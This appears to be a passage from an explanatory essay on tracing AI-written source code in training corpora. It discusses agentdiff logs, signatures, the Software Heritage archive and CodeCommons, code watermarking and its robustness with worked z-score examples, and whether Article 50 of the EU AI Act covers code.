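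Privacy is a stronger objection to agentdiff records than to trailers, because each record includes an excerpt from the prompt as well as the agent and model. Prompts can contain customers' names, unreleased plans or an embarrassing misunderstanding, and an employer could use the log to compare how much each programmer types. A public record with only line ranges and a model name would be just as useful to a corpus builder, and the developer could keep the conversation private.

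### What a program can check

An automated check can confirm that a label exists and has the right form. `checkpatch.pl` can recognise a valid tag, and a similar script can require a `Signed-off-by` line that matches the author's address. A script can also reject a line-level log that lists ranges not found in the file.

agentdiff signs its records with ed25519, a standard signature method, so anyone with the public key can detect later changes to a record. As with a signed commit, the signature doesn't show that the record is accurate. A developer could sign a log that credits the agent with code the developer typed, or an empty log for code the agent wrote.

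An AI company's servers could sign a fingerprint of each edit its model produces, which would let anyone verify later that the model had produced those exact lines. This would rule out false credit, such as the Copilot trailers that VS Code briefly added to human-written commits. Changing a single character would break the match unless the system fingerprinted each line separately, and then short lines such as `return None` would match by accident. Code without a signature could still have come from any model.

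In any labelling scheme, a check can confirm that a label marking code as AI-written is genuine, but not that an unlabelled line was written by a human. A logging program comes closest to confirming the latter because it records activity in the editor, but it would still record code that Maya pasted from a chatbot in her browser as typed by her. A corpus builder can therefore use labels to collect AI-written code, as Zi and colleagues did for AgentPack, but not to collect human-written code.

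### Software Heritage and CodeCommons

When a copied file loses its history, an archive may be able to recover it. Software Heritage is a non-profit archive of public source code that keeps every version it finds, along with the development history. By May 2026 it had collected more than 50 billion items from over 5,000 platforms, according to its director in *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026). Each item has an identifier computed from its content, called a SWHID, and the SWHID is now an international standard.

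Suppose Maya's file, with the agent's fix, turns up in a more popular project under another person's name. The two files are identical, so they have the same SWHID. A search of the archive would find both repositories, and the earlier one leads to Maya's commit and its trailer. If she had deleted her repository, the archive might still have a copy. The archive would thus recover the labels that deduplication loses when it keeps the popular copy.

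The method works only for exact copies. If the second project adds one comment, the file gets a completely different SWHID. Software Heritage is therefore developing ways to find similar code, and by May 2026 it had its first prototypes of a search by meaning. The archive also can't recover a label that was never public, such as a trailer that Maya deleted before she pushed her commit.

CodeCommons, which has €5 million from the French government, aims to turn the Software Heritage archive into a source of well-documented training data. Software Heritage's *CodeCommons* (2025) describes plans to add licences, dependencies, vulnerabilities and discussions to the archived code. An "attribution graph" would link each file to its original repositories, authors and discussion threads, to credit human authors and help model builders respect their licences. Neither the plan nor Di Cosmo's account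 of its progress mentions a field for AI-written code.

Without such a field, the graph could make misattribution worse by crediting Maya as the original author of thousands of copies of an agent's function. But the project already plans to collect the commit histories and pull requests that contain most signatures. CodeCommons could run one set of signature rules over the whole archive and publish the results with the rules' version number and error rates. This would be the most useful remedy for corpus builders, because one organisation would do the work once, and it would also cover code already published.

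### How a code watermark works

A watermark is the only label that could reach a corpus like The Stack v3 without any history, because it is in the choice of words. The standard method, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), works as follows:

1. Before the model writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. The green share is γ.
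2. The program raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model chooses them more often.
3. To test a text, somebody with the key repeats the division for each of its T tokens and counts the green ones, g.
4. The test compares g with the number expected by chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. By chance alone, a z at least that high would occur in about one text in 90,000. Among a million human files of that length, the test would wrongly flag about 11, whereas the best detector in Horikawa and colleagues' test would wrongly flag about 63,000 of a million human commits. (Code repeats itself, so its tokens aren't independent and the real error rate may be higher.)

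Code offers fewer free choices than prose. Suppose the watermarking program multiplies the odds of green tokens by 7.4. When a green and a red token are equally likely, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But after `for i in`, the token `range` may have a probability of 99%. If `range` is red, the model still picks it 93% of the time. A larger multiplier would produce more green tokens, but also more code that doesn't work.

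If Maya's eleven lines contain 120 tokens, 90 of them nearly forced and 30 free, about 45 of the forced tokens will be green by chance. With the watermark, about 26 of the free tokens will also be green. The total is 71, compared with the 60 expected by chance, so z is only 2.0, which about one in 44 human texts would also reach.

SWEET, which Lee and colleagues presented in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2024), does not watermark the forced tokens. It measures the model's uncertainty at each step, and it applies the watermark and later counts green tokens only where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In the example, the test would find 26 green tokens out of 30, compared with an expected 15, which gives a z of 4.0. Leaving the forced tokens unchanged also makes the code less likely to break.

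However, the tester has to know which tokens the model was free to choose. This requires running the same model, or a similar one, over every file, preferably with the original prompt, which a corpus builder never has. Running a language model over 173 million repositories would also take far more computation than a text search.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short code and in files that mix human and AI code. With γ = 0.5, the highest possible z is √T, so code with fewer than 16 counted tokens can never reach 4, which rules out most single-line completions. If the 200 tokens with a z of 4.2 sit in an otherwise human file of 2,000 tokens, the z for the whole file is 1.3. A tester could examine the file in sections, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm.

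Ordinary maintenance also weakens the watermark. When somebody renames a variable or runs a formatter that changes the quotation marks, the new tokens are green only by chance. So is the token after each of them, because a token's colour depends on the one before it. If this happens to 12 of Maya's 30 free tokens, the green count falls from 26 to about 22 and z from 4.0 to 2.6. *Is Watermarking LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh et al., 2024) found that simple changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables and inserting unused code, can effectively erase watermarks. Anyone who wants to remove a watermark can therefore do so, and it is useful mainly for code whose contributors aren't trying to hide that AI wrote it.

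Even with a durable watermark, a corpus builder would need a key or a testing service from every model maker, and publishing the keys would make watermarks easy to forge. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can leave the watermark out. A company could still use a private watermark for the narrower but still valuable purpose of recognising its own models' output in its next crawl.

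### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law may eventually lead companies to adopt such marks. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

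The article's wording alone doesn't settle whether providers must mark code. The article covers "text" but doesn't mention source code. Code is text in the ordinary sense, and the chatbots that write it also write prose, which the article clearly covers. But the Act's preamble justifies the duty by the risks of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, which have little to do with, for example, a function that handles empty files. The article also exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. This exemption could cover short completions, but hardly an agent that writes a whole change.

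Even on the broad reading, the duty would do little for a training corpus. It applies to the company that provides the system, and only as far as marking is technically feasible, but code that can be written in only a few ways is hard to mark. Article 50(4) separately requires some users to disclose AI-generated text, but only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Maya could therefore receive marked code from her agent, lose the mark when she reformats the file, and push it to GitHub under her own name without breaking either rule.
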